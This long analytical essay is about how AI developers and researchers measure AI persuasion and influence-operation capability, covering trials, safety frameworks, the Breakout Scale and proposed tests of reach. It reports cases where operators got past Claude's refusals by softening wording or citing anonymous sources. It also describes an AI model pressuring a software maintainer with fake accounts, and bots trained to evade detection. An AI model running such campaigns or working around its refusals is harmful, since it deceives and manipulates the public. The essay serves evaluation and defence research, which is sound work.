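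The weaker effect has at least two plausible causes. The covert arguments were short and came in the middle of discussions about something else. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with the 212 words the open chatbot wrote on the subject. Some users had also received the covert argument weeks before the final survey. Among users whose conversations offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, receiving it had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations, though these users were not a random group.

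Counting exposures would therefore have been almost as misleading as a survey trial. It would have shown that 60 per cent of the covert group saw the argument, but not how little it affected most of them. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for arguments saw more than twice as many as users whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would probably lose more of them.

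The experiment tested persuasion by a company that controls a chatbot, not by an operator with fake accounts. An operator can look for people already arguing about politics, so the scarcity of political conversations matters less. But people had used this chatbot for a month and trusted it somewhat, an advantage a stranger's account lacks.

### What the trials leave out

Most participants in these trials are paid. The *Levers* participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so payment does not explain all of their attention. But payment got them to start, and very few people started a conversation when Chen and colleagues only advertised one. Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary engagement a critical bottleneck for AI persuasion.

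Participants also know they are in a study, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. In the debater trial, Hackenburg and colleagues reply that such politeness would not last for months. That is a fair defence of the 1.9 points that remained, but a weaker one of the other 11, which could have been real changes of mind that faded or partly politeness all along. The petitions are better evidence, because signing one meant giving a real name and email address to a campaign group.

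The trials also had no second persuader arguing the other side. The debaters and the AI models competed to produce the larger effect, but each participant heard from only one of them in any conversation. In an election, a voter who hears from one side usually hears from the other too. If both sides used equally persuasive models, much of the effect might cancel out. These trials can't show whether it would, or whether the side that spoke last or more often would win.

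Finally, the trials don't record what happens when participants talk to other people. A participant who changes their mind may convince a friend, or may drop the new view after talking to family who disagree. The Indiana simulations, by contrast, model sharing but not beliefs. The trials also don't show whether the arguments that persuade people are the ones they share, and people are unlikely to repost a nine-minute exchange full of statistics.

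A trial also holds exposure constant by giving everyone in the treatment group the message, but exposure is what varies most outside trials. Ben Tappin, a co-author of several of these trials, points out in his 2025 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content. Persuasiveness varies far less. The most persuasive combination in the *Levers* study would have had only 1.7 times the effect of the average one.

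### The case for a captive audience

Researchers who run these trials can reply that the trials are meant to isolate a message's effect on people who receive it. If participants could ignore the message, a weak result might mean either that the argument was poor or that nobody read it. Chen and colleagues accept this, and say they are not criticizing earlier trials by pointing out the missing comparisons, since those trials were designed to answer different questions.

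The covert experiment supports the reply. It ended with an open conversation, which served as a conventional trial and showed that people would change their minds about basic income when a chatbot made a sustained case. Without that trial, Velez and colleagues could not have told whether their chatbot was bad at arguing or seldom got the chance to argue properly.

Trials with a captive audience may also give a useful upper limit on persuasion, since a model that can't persuade people who are paid to listen is unlikely to persuade people who are scrolling past. Persuasion outside the trials could still exceed that limit, because a single session leaves out the trust that might build over months and the pressure of seeing many accounts agree. In the covert experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew with time, but that chatbot acted alone and made only brief remarks. None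 of these trials tested a group of accounts that seemed to agree independently, which is the main danger Schroeder and colleagues describe.

The defence is weakest when someone uses a trial to rank models or methods by how dangerous they would be in an operation, because the rankings depend on the trial's conditions. Instructions to use facts made Claude more persuasive and GPT-5 less so, the best strategy for changing opinions was among the worst for getting signatures, and the models' advantage over expert debaters disappeared when they were limited to human length and speed. A trial comparing models for use in fake accounts would have to make them write as fake accounts do.

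## How influence capability is measured now

AI developers disagree on whether and how to test a model's influence capability before release. Google measures how much a conversation with the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Anthropic measures how well a model can run a simulated influence campaign. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main safety framework in 2025. After release, Anthropic and OpenAI rate the operations they catch by how far the content spread. Google's rules allow evidence from real misuse to change a risk assessment, but nobody appears to have published a method for relating pre-release test results to how far real operations spread.

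### OpenAI's dropped category

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks in its models. The first version, from December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI graded the risk in each from "low", meaning not yet a significant problem, to "critical".

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also lists research categories for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking, such as long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests. Neither list includes persuasion.

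When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations into misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

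In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had been one of the best things about the original framework. He also thinks a company will fail if it defends only against threats it can describe in detail.

OpenAI has explained where the work went, but a company can ban a use and still measure how good its model would be at it. A better argument for the change is that the framework is about severe harm, and persuasion usually causes harm slowly enough for people to respond. Google makes a similar point about manipulation, but uses it to justify moderate security for such models, not to stop testing them. OpenAI's framework no longer requires it to measure persuasion, so the main figures it publishes on influence are the ratings from its misuse investigations.

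### Google's threshold and tests

Google added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The newest version that Google DeepMind lists, 3.1 (April 2026), sets a "critical capability level" for each type of risk, the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

A model reaches Google's level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among its users in high-stakes situations that Google has identified. This must also cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially" or "severe".

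The definition is about people who interact with the model, so it fits a chatbot that talks someone into a bad investment better than fake accounts whose posts people scroll past. The condition about severe harm makes the number of people affected relevant, but Google's tests don't measure it.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests on 610 people whom Google recruited through Prolific. 421 of them talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a particular position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments about the same topic. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and Google recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

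Google compared the groups using odds ratios. For example, if 60 of 200 people signed a petition after talking with the chatbot and 40 of 200 signed after reading the flashcards, the odds of signing would be 60 to 140 (0.43) and 40 to 160 (0.25). The odds ratio would be 0.43 divided by 0.25, or 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the flashcards.

The flashcards also contain arguments, so they are harder for the chatbot to beat than the control condition in most persuasion trials, which has no arguments. The results therefore can't be compared with the effect of about 10 points in those trials. They show how much the chatbot adds to a printed list of arguments, which is closer to measuring uplift.

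Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both beat the flashcards on most measures. Google found no significant difference between the two models, and neither came near Google's alert threshold, an early warning that a model may soon reach the critical level. But a study of this size could easily miss a moderate improvement. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models and about 30 per cent of them signed, the gap between the models would have had to be roughly 9 percentage points or more to be statistically significant.

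Google also measures propensity, which is how often a model tries to manipulate. A chatbot plays a user with a decision to make, and an automated system counts the manipulative tactics in the tested model's replies. The system also counts them in the conversations from the human study. Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help the user decide. There was no sign that this made it more effective, so counting tactics is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people.

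Outside testers examined whether the model would help someone with harmful aims. They sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers.

Google has since repeated the human study on a larger scale. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with over 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The full paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), covers public policy, finance and health. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. A single manipulation score could therefore be misleading, and a test on investments or dietary supplements is a poor guide to what a model could do in an election.

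King warns that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them. According to the same article, Google will next study audio, video, images and agentic capabilities, meaning a model's ability to carry out a series of actions by itself. Testing agentic capabilities would bring the studies closer to the work of running an influence operation.

### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

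Anthropic already tests whether a model can run an influence campaign. According to the summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the company introduced the test with Claude Mythos Preview. The model receives tools for using a simulated social media platform and has to carry out a campaign from start to finish while moderators and opponents try to counter it. One scenario is a voter suppression campaign that poses as a grassroots movement.

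Anthropic runs the test on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests. The score is meant to show what the model could do for an operator who got past its safeguards, and refusals would hide that ability.

In July 2026, Anthropic judged the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to be well below the level needed to run an influence operation autonomously, while the version with normal safety training refused. By September, however, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored in the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

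Anthropic called that result inconclusive for two reasons. The test appears to be saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish a good model from a much better one. The targets were also simulated, and real people may be harder to influence. Saturation could make the score understate the model's ability, while overly compliant targets would make the score overstate it.

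Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the model above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the same test. The company has continued to report on the subject, and the contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes a section on malicious influence campaigns.

This test is the closest of those described here to what an operator does. A model has to plan, post and deal with moderation, all of which affect how many people an operation reaches. But software simulates the audience, so the test shares the main weakness of the simulated networks of AI agents described earlier.

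Anthropic separately tests whether its models comply with harmful requests, both in single messages and over longer conversations. In the longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on requests related to influence operations. Anthropic also bans deceptive political campaigns in its usage policy and uses automated classifiers to help enforce the rules.

A refusal rate is a poor measure of how much refusals hinder a determined operator. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes how Claude refused parts of the work on the Malaysian election platform, and the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building. In the Central African Republic operation, Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The refusals may have prevented the worst content, but both operations continued until Anthropic removed the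 accounts.

### The European code of practice

In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess their most capable models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also includes harmful manipulation among the four main risks in its template for company safety frameworks.

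The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations, such as millions of voters, or people who make important decisions, such as a single minister. The code requires an assessment but doesn't specify a manipulation test or a passing score, so a developer could measure attitudes, refusals or simulated campaigns.

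The code has still affected what companies do. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the code and California's AI law, and its system card reports the influence test outside the section on its own catastrophic risk policy. OpenAI also signed the code, so it has to assess harmful manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the three dangerous capabilities that the company assesses, along with cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

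| Framework or tests | Effect on people | Willingness to comply or manipulate | Ability to run a campaign | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not required since 2025 | Handled outside the framework | Not required | None |
| Google | Opinions, donations and petitions, compared with flashcards | Count of manipulative tactics, harmful prompts from outside testers | Agentic studies planned | Exploratory, no published number |
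| Anthropic, 2026 system cards | No human trial among the influence tests described | Harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations | Simulated campaign | "Tier 2", with an inconclusive result for Mythos 5.1 |
| EU code of practice | Developer chooses the method | Developer chooses the method | Developer chooses the method | Developer sets it |

### How the Breakout Scale works

After releasing a model, companies can study real operations instead of simulated ones. Anthropic and OpenAI rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale is based on what investigators can observe from outside, mainly whether content has spread to new communities, platforms and media.

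Suppose an operator wants the residents of a coastal city to believe that their port is about to be sold to a foreign company. The operation could climb the scale like this:

| Category | What qualifies | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Content stays in one community on one platform | Forty fake X accounts post the rumour and repost one another |
| Two | Content is on several platforms but doesn't spread to new communities, or spreads on only one platform | The operator adds a Facebook page and a TikTok channel, which real users ignore |
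| Three | Content spreads to real communities on several platforms | A dockworkers' group on Facebook and local football fans on X share the rumour |
| Four | Content moves from social media into mainstream media | A regional newspaper reports the sale as fact |
| Five | A celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it | A famous singer repeats the claim to her followers |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or involves a call for violence | The city council suspends talks with investors |

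An operation can skip categories. If the newspaper had found the rumour on one of the original X accounts, the operation would have gone straight from Category One to Category Four.

The categories rank operations by seriousness, not by how many people they reach. If two million people watched the TikTok video but it spread nowhere else, the operation would remain in Category Two, while a report in a newspaper with 5,000 readers would raise it to Category Four. The category numbers also can't be averaged or subtracted. Saying that an AI model gave an operator "two categories" of uplift would make no sense, because the step from Two to Three may involve a few hundred people and the step from Three to Four a whole country.

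Deciding what counts as spread takes judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake news operation in Category Three and the Malaysian election platform in Category Two, though both were active on several platforms with no sign of a wider audience. By Nimmo's definitions, the Bangladeshi case also looks like Category Two, unless some of the channels that carried its videos belonged to real communities.

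Cause and effect are hard to establish for ratings near the top. In the example, the council might have suspended the talks because of the rumour, or because an investor pulled out. An investigator who sees only the rumour and the decision could easily credit the operation with both.

### Operations that don't try to go viral

An effective operation can also get a low rating. Suppose the port operator, instead of spreading viral rumours, has one fake account join the dockworkers' 300-member group. For a year the account chats about shifts and overtime. A week before the union election, it tells the group that one candidate has taken money from the port's owners. This could decide the election, but the operation stays in Category One because the claim never leaves one group on one platform.

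In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used fake social media personas to promote its clients' political messages. The company said such operations required new ways of evaluating influence, "centered around relationship building and community integration", to use alongside the Breakout Scale. It expected such operations to become more common as AI made them easier to run.

In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, operators used a copy of a real activist's account to talk live with his contacts inside Iran. Such a deception could seriously harm a handful of people, but the number of platforms and news outlets it reached would not measure that harm.

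A 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, takes up Anthropic's suggestion. It argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that need to go viral but fits others badly, and that AI will probably make this mismatch worse. It proposes a framework that covers three things the scale leaves out.

One channel of influence is conversation between a person and an AI system. A chatbot that persuades a thousand people in private may leave no public posts to trace. Another is community integration, where an account becomes a trusted member of a group, as in the dockworkers example. The last is the information in the models themselves, which matters if false claims shape a chatbot's answers. The fake news sites that seem to be written for chatbots would be an attempt to shape those answers.

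The paper applies the framework to case studies in which the Breakout Scale gives a limited picture. It aims to assess both an operation's impact and how much AI adds to the operation. Case studies can show that a new framework captures something the old one misses, but showing that its ratings are accurate would require independent evidence of what each operation achieved, such as interviews with members of an infiltrated group.

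The Breakout Scale is easier for outsiders to apply than a broader framework would be. Journalists and outside researchers can check whether a newspaper repeated a claim, but they usually can't see private conversations or tell whom a group trusts. Platforms and AI companies hold much of the data that a broader framework needs, but each holds only part of it. A new scale may therefore be better suited to companies that share data than to outside investigators.

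### Two sets of results

Even when one company does both kinds of measurement, the results are hard to combine. In September 2026 Anthropic published its test of Mythos 5.1 and its report on nine real influence operations. The test used a version of the company's most capable model with reduced safety training, and its targets were simulated people. The real operations targeted actual people using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models with their safeguards in place, and none used a Fable or Mythos model. The low ratings of several operations therefore can't show that the high test score was a false alarm.

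The ratings also depend on factors that model tests don't measure. An early ban helped keep LKM's fake news sites in Category Two, and an established radio station helped the operator in the Central African Republic reach Category Four. A model's pre-release test score could not have predicted either rating without information about the operator's media access and how soon someone would intervene.

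Anthropic uses the behaviour of the operations it finds to improve its safeguards and its systems for detecting similar activity. But the company says that it can't observe an operation directly once the content is live, and that it then relies on public research and data from other companies. It doesn't explain how an operation's eventual spread would change the scoring of its simulated campaigns.

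Google's framework comes closest to formally linking past misuse to risk assessment. Google says it may update its risk assessments and precautions based on monitoring after release, including information about incidents. When it judges the remaining risk from a model that has reached a critical level, it can also consider how often related misuse has happened and how severe it was. A successful influence operation could therefore affect how Google treats a later model.

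However, these provisions apply to all the risks in the framework, and Google does not say how it would weigh an influence operation's spread. Google does not specify whether a campaign that reached national news should lower the alert threshold, prompt a new human study, or lead to a different kind of test. It also does not explain how it would separate the model's contribution from that of the operator's existing audience.

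## Whether evaluations should measure reach

A simple formula connects what persuasion trials measure with what misuse investigations record:

people changed = people reached × share who pay attention × effect on those who do × share in whom it lasts.

The effect is the share of people paying attention who change their minds or act differently because of the message. Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer reach to the others. The case for measuring reach has to be that AI changes reach more than it changes the other factors, or that reach varies more between models.

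### A worked example

Take an operation that tries to change votes in a country of 50 million people. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Factor | Value | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share who pay attention | 5% | 10,000 |
| Effect on those who do | 2% | 200 |
| Share in whom it lasts until election day | 25% | 50 |

If the operator doubles any one of the four values, the operation changes 100 votes instead of 50.

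The factors differ in how far they can rise. Attention, effect and persistence are shares, so they can't exceed 100 per cent. From these starting values, attention could grow at most 20-fold, the effect 50-fold and persistence fourfold, while reach could grow 250-fold before the operation ran out of people. The practical limits are all lower, but an operator with a small audience could still expand its reach a lot.

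Suppose one new model makes arguments 50 per cent more persuasive, while another writes no better than its predecessors but triples the audience an operator can reach. The first model raises the total from 50 votes to 75, and the second to 150. The first would still get the higher risk rating in a persuasion trial.

Neither a count of views nor an ordinary persuasion trial measures the share of people who pay attention. In the chatbot advertising test by Chen and colleagues, that share was 0.9 per cent of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement. If the conversations worked as well as those in the survey, the effect was 13 per cent, and 38 per cent of it lasted five weeks. Together, these shares leave about four people still persuaded after five weeks, and attention is by far the smallest of the three.

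Economists also separate exposure from effect. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018), which builds on a study of Fox News and voting, defines the persuasion rate as the share of people who act when exposed to a message, out of those who would not have acted without it. Suppose a television channel reaches 60 per cent of one town and 10 per cent of a similar town, and the party it favours wins 43 per cent of the vote in the first and 40 per cent in the second. A 50-point difference in exposure goes with a 3-point difference in votes, or 6 extra votes per 100 people exposed. Without the channel, about 60 per cent of people would not have voted for the party, so the persuasion rate is 6 / 60, or 10 per cent. The calculation goes wrong if people who choose to watch the channel already lean towards the party.

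### AI's contribution and differences between models

Testing before release is most useful for factors that vary between models. A factor such as reach can change a lot when operators adopt AI but differ little from one model to another. If every capable model tripled an operator's audience, one good study would establish that, and repeating it for every release wouldn't help anyone decide which model was riskier.

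AI has made content cheaper to produce. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) showed that small models on ordinary hardware can write coherent political messages in the voice of an invented persona. The persona's design explained more of the behaviour than the choice of model did. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mainly help less capable groups with production and monitoring, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. Production isn't one of the four factors, so cheaper content adds to the total only if it wins a larger audience, holds attention better or persuades more people.

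Models differ somewhat in persuasiveness. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the most persuasive of the four newest models had about 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive. Nobody appears to have published a similar range for reach. A reach test might distinguish models better than a persuasion trial does, or it might show that they all perform alike.

The effects of persuasion fade, whether the persuader is a person or an AI. Most of the change in opinion in the debater trials had disappeared months later. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. If effects fade this much, an operator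 gains by reaching the same people repeatedly. An account can reach its followers every day, so a follower is worth more to an operator than a single view.

### The evidence for reach

The weak results of many AI-assisted operations suggest that distribution is their main limit, and research on ordinary content shows that exposure can matter far more than persuasiveness. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) describes a study that combined experiments on 18,725 people with data on 13,206 links about vaccines to estimate how the links affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million American Facebook users. Unflagged content that encouraged doubt about vaccines had 46 times the total effect of content flagged as misinformation.

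The flagged posts did more harm per view, but far fewer people saw them. One Chicago Tribune article about a doctor who died after a vaccination reached more than 50 million users. That was over six times the views of all the flagged content combined, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

Reach also matters when an operator isn't trying to persuade anyone. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) describes operations that spread alternative stories to distract people from an unfavourable one. Such an operation can succeed even if nobody believes the new stories, as long as they hold people's attention. A persuasion trial would find no effect in that case. The harm is similar to that in the Indiana simulations, where fake messages crowd out real ones.

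But large differences between posts don't imply large differences between models. The vaccine article came from a major newspaper with its own audience. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* compares widely seen content with typical content, not one AI model with another. Justifying a reach test for every new model would require evidence that the choice of model affects which content becomes widely seen.

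### Platforms, budgets and luck

AI developers control little of what determines reach. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* lists four things an operator needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the content, and a susceptible audience. Developers have most control over the first two. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a very persuasive AI has to get past platforms' checks on accounts.

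Operators can also reach people with money instead of skill. In Chen and colleagues' cost study, YouTube estimated that a month of unskippable advertisements could reach 42 million people. Showing each of them one advertisement would cost $2.1 million at the study's price of 5 cents a view. An operator with that budget and an account that YouTube accepts doesn't need a language model to find an audience.

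This objection doesn't rule out a reach test, because an evaluator can measure uplift by comparing groups of operators with the same platform, budget and time. The result applies only to those conditions, though. A model might increase reach a lot on a site with weak account checks and not at all on a site with strict ones.

Luck is a harder problem. If the reach of otherwise similar campaigns typically varied by a factor of ten in either direction, an evaluator would need about 170 campaigns with a model and 170 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model doubles reach. If reach typically varied by a factor of three, about 40 of each would be enough. Persuasion trials need thousands of participants, but each participant contributes a few minutes, while a campaign may take a team several weeks.

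### One maintainer and a hundred million users

Some attacks need to reach very few people. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the only person they had to influence. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that AI swarms could harass politicians, journalists and whistleblowers until they withdraw from public life. A count of people reached would rate such attacks close to zero. The formula above would too, because it gives a minister the same weight as anyone else.

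For these attacks, an evaluator would do better to measure decisions. Volunteers could play the maintainer or the official, and the evaluator could record how often they approve the code or change the policy when the accounts argue for it. Persuasiveness matters a great deal, and so does keeping several false identities consistent.

A popular chatbot is the opposite case because it already has an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, and whoever controls what a chatbot says can reach its users. With reach fixed, the chatbot's total influence depends on how often it raises a subject and how much each conversation changes people's views. If the 1-point effect in the eight-week covert experiment is real, the same effect across 100 million users would equal the total effect of open conversations that moved more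 than 8 million people by 12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues add that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

A developer needs different tests for different threats. It should assess its own chatbot by measuring the effect of conversations in ordinary use. To find out what its model could do for an operator with fake accounts, it would also need to know how many people the accounts could reach.

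### When one factor changes another

Changing one factor often changes the others. Appealing posts spread further, so better writing can raise reach without making anyone more likely to believe the message. But if lengthening a post doubled its effect on each reader and cut its audience by two-thirds, its total effect would fall by a third.

The makeup of an audience also changes as it grows. The first 500 followers of an account about a port strike probably care about the strike. The next 50,000 may have followed it for a joke it posted, and a smaller share of them will read an argument about port ownership.

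An evaluator therefore can't safely take reach from one experiment and persuasiveness from another and multiply them, because the product is likely to be less accurate than either estimate. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about five. It would be better to measure as many factors as possible on the same content and report them separately than to publish a single estimate of the number of people persuaded.

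Every choice of audience also has at least one drawback. Members of the public have not agreed to take part, volunteers know they are in a study, and nobody has shown that simulated people respond as real people do.

### Uplift trials in a closed network

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that could serve as a template. Researchers recruited 225 Americans and asked them to spend at least 30 minutes a day for five days on DartPost, a social platform built for research. Four campaigns, each with 20 bots, promoted causes such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food.

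The software behind each campaign had learned by trial and error when its bots should post, like, follow or stay quiet. It earned points for gaining human followers and shifting opinion, and lost points when an automated detector suspended an account. The researchers used a closed platform because major platforms ban such bots.

To measure uplift, an evaluator could recruit teams with campaign experience and give them all the same accounts, budget and time. Half the teams, chosen at random, would also get the AI model. The evaluator would then compare how many participants saw each team's posts, followed its accounts and still followed them at the end. This would test most of an operator's work, and could catch mistakes that a test of single messages can't detect.

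Each team would need its own network. Feeds have limited room, so if two teams shared a network, the team with the model might gain space partly by pushing out the other team's posts. The comparison would then exaggerate how much the model helped.

The artificial audience is the main threat to validity. Only 86 of the 225 recruits used DartPost actively, so there was almost one bot for every active person, although most of the bots started in reserve. Participants also earned bonuses for identifying bots, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. A new trial could recruit a broader group and drop the bonuses, but people on a five-day network would still have no old friends or reputations there.

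The ethical concerns are fairly minor if participants consent and the researchers explain the deception afterwards. The results could also help real operators. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because someone could train a more persuasive model on conversations labelled with their persuasive effect.

### Volunteers in a mock feed

A smaller experiment can test whether people choose to follow an AI account. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. The researchers told all participants that a bot might be present. Participants rated how strongly they believed a political statement, read three responses to it and could then change their rating. For some participants, one response came from an AI account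 that tailored accurate information to them. Participants then saw six responses and chose three of their authors to follow.

Over three rounds, 70.2 per cent of the people with an AI account in their feed followed it at least once, and 54.4 per cent of those followed it every time. Together, these figures imply that participants followed the AI account in 49 to 60 per cent of rounds. Participants had to follow three of six accounts in each round, so random choice would have given a rate of 50 per cent, which means the AI account was at best moderately popular.

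The experiment has the advantage of measuring following and belief together. People with the AI account moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.1 points for the others. But the account was honest, and a test of influence operations would need accounts that push a chosen position. The test would also need to let people choose to follow nobody, include accounts run by skilled humans for comparison, and check some weeks later who was still following.

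Researchers can make a mock feed more realistic by telling participants less. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), volunteers downloaded an app called Spark Social from an ordinary app store to test a new social network. They believed they were interacting with other users, but AI ran the accounts in their feeds. This removes some of the suspicion that a warning creates, but it deceives people who had agreed only to test an app. The harm is easier to limit than in a public experiment, because researchers can choose the topics, screen the participants and tell them the truth afterwards.

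### Cost per real follower

Follower counts don't reflect how much the operator spent. An evaluator could instead divide the total cost of a campaign by the number of real people who still follow its accounts after a month.

In an invented example, a human-run account costs $300 a month in wages and gains 60 lasting followers, or $5 per follower. An AI-run account costs $20, including computing and a phone number, and gains 30 followers, or 67 cents each. For the same money, the operator can gain more than seven times as many followers with AI-run accounts, even though each account gains half as many. A test that compared one account of each kind would miss this advantage.

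Early figures exist for followers gained, but not for their cost. *Understanding the impact of socialbot attacks in online social networks* (2014) analyses a 2011 contest in which nine bots each had 300 target users. After 21 days, 192 of the 2,700 targets (7 per cent) were following a bot, an average of about one new follower per bot per day.

The measure is useful because it reflects every obstacle to distribution, such as account suspensions and identity checks. For the same reason, a figure from one platform may not apply to another, or to the same platform after it changes its rules. The evaluator also has to exclude fake followers, and some real followers will never read a post.

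Measuring the true price requires a test on a real platform, which makes this design the hardest to justify ethically. The University of Zurich researchers said that disclosing their use of AI would have made their Reddit experiment unfeasible. The university defended the project as important and low-risk, but the lead researcher received a formal warning, according to Retraction Watch. The forum's moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. The university's ethics committee later told 404 Media that it planned to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Permission from moderators would make a live test easier to defend, though many participants still wouldn't know they were taking part.

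Live tests can also use harmless content. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) used accounts that looked human and accounts that looked like bots to give Reddit users symbolic awards. The awards did not make recipients more active, though they encouraged users to communicate directly. Giving awards does far less harm than inventing a rape victim to win an argument, but it is little help in estimating how many followers a political operation could gain.

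A platform could measure reach without new deception by studying accounts it has already removed. It knows how long each account lasted and how many followers the account gained. It would have to estimate what the operator paid and would often not know which AI model the operator used.

### Simulated stress tests

Schroeder and colleagues propose that leading AI developers submit their models to standardised persuasion "stress-tests", but they don't specify what the tests would contain. They give more detail about a related idea, in which researchers would release simulated swarms into synthetic networks that copy a platform's connections, posting patterns and recommender system. The main purpose would be to improve swarm detection, though they also hope to learn the limits of the swarms' persuasive power.

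Schroeder and his co-author Meeyoung Cha have since helped build such a simulator. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 1,000 AI operators on 10,000 simulated civilians and compared the results with matched runs without operators. The simulator records separately whether each post became visible, whether a civilian encountered it and whether that civilian's opinion changed. A language model rates how persuasive the post is, and a fixed rule multiplies that rating by the civilian's trust in the source and several other values to calculate the change in opinion.

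In both main experiments, about 49 per cent of civilians had some contact with an operator. In one, trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points on a ten-point scale, relative to the runs without operators. In the other, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 points. An evaluation that measured only reach would have scored the two campaigns equally, although the effect in the first was 2.6 times as large.

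An evaluator could give the operators a different model in each run while keeping the civilians and the rating model the same. Comparing the results would show whether a model can plan a campaign, keep its characters consistent and adapt when a message fails. The comparison would not measure how easily real people change their minds, because the researchers chose the rule that changes the civilians' opinions. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

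The results may also depend on which model plays the audience. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites a study in which different models gave significantly different answers when playing the same persona. Only one model reproduced the expected finding that the wording of a choice sways economists less than other people. An evaluator should therefore repeat each test with several audience models and check whether the operators still rank in the same order.

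Simulations cost less than human trials and deceive nobody, though software that can run a simulated campaign might also help someone rehearse a real one. A developer could run simulations for every release and save closed-network trials for models that do much better than their predecessors. This works only if the simulation is hard enough to separate good models from better ones, and Anthropic's simulated campaigns may no longer be hard enough.

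### Checking tests against real operations

A test score is more useful if it predicts what happens outside the test. To check whether a score does, an evaluator could reconstruct operations that companies have exposed, give AI models the same tasks and resources in a closed network or simulation, and see whether the operations that spread furthest also score highest.

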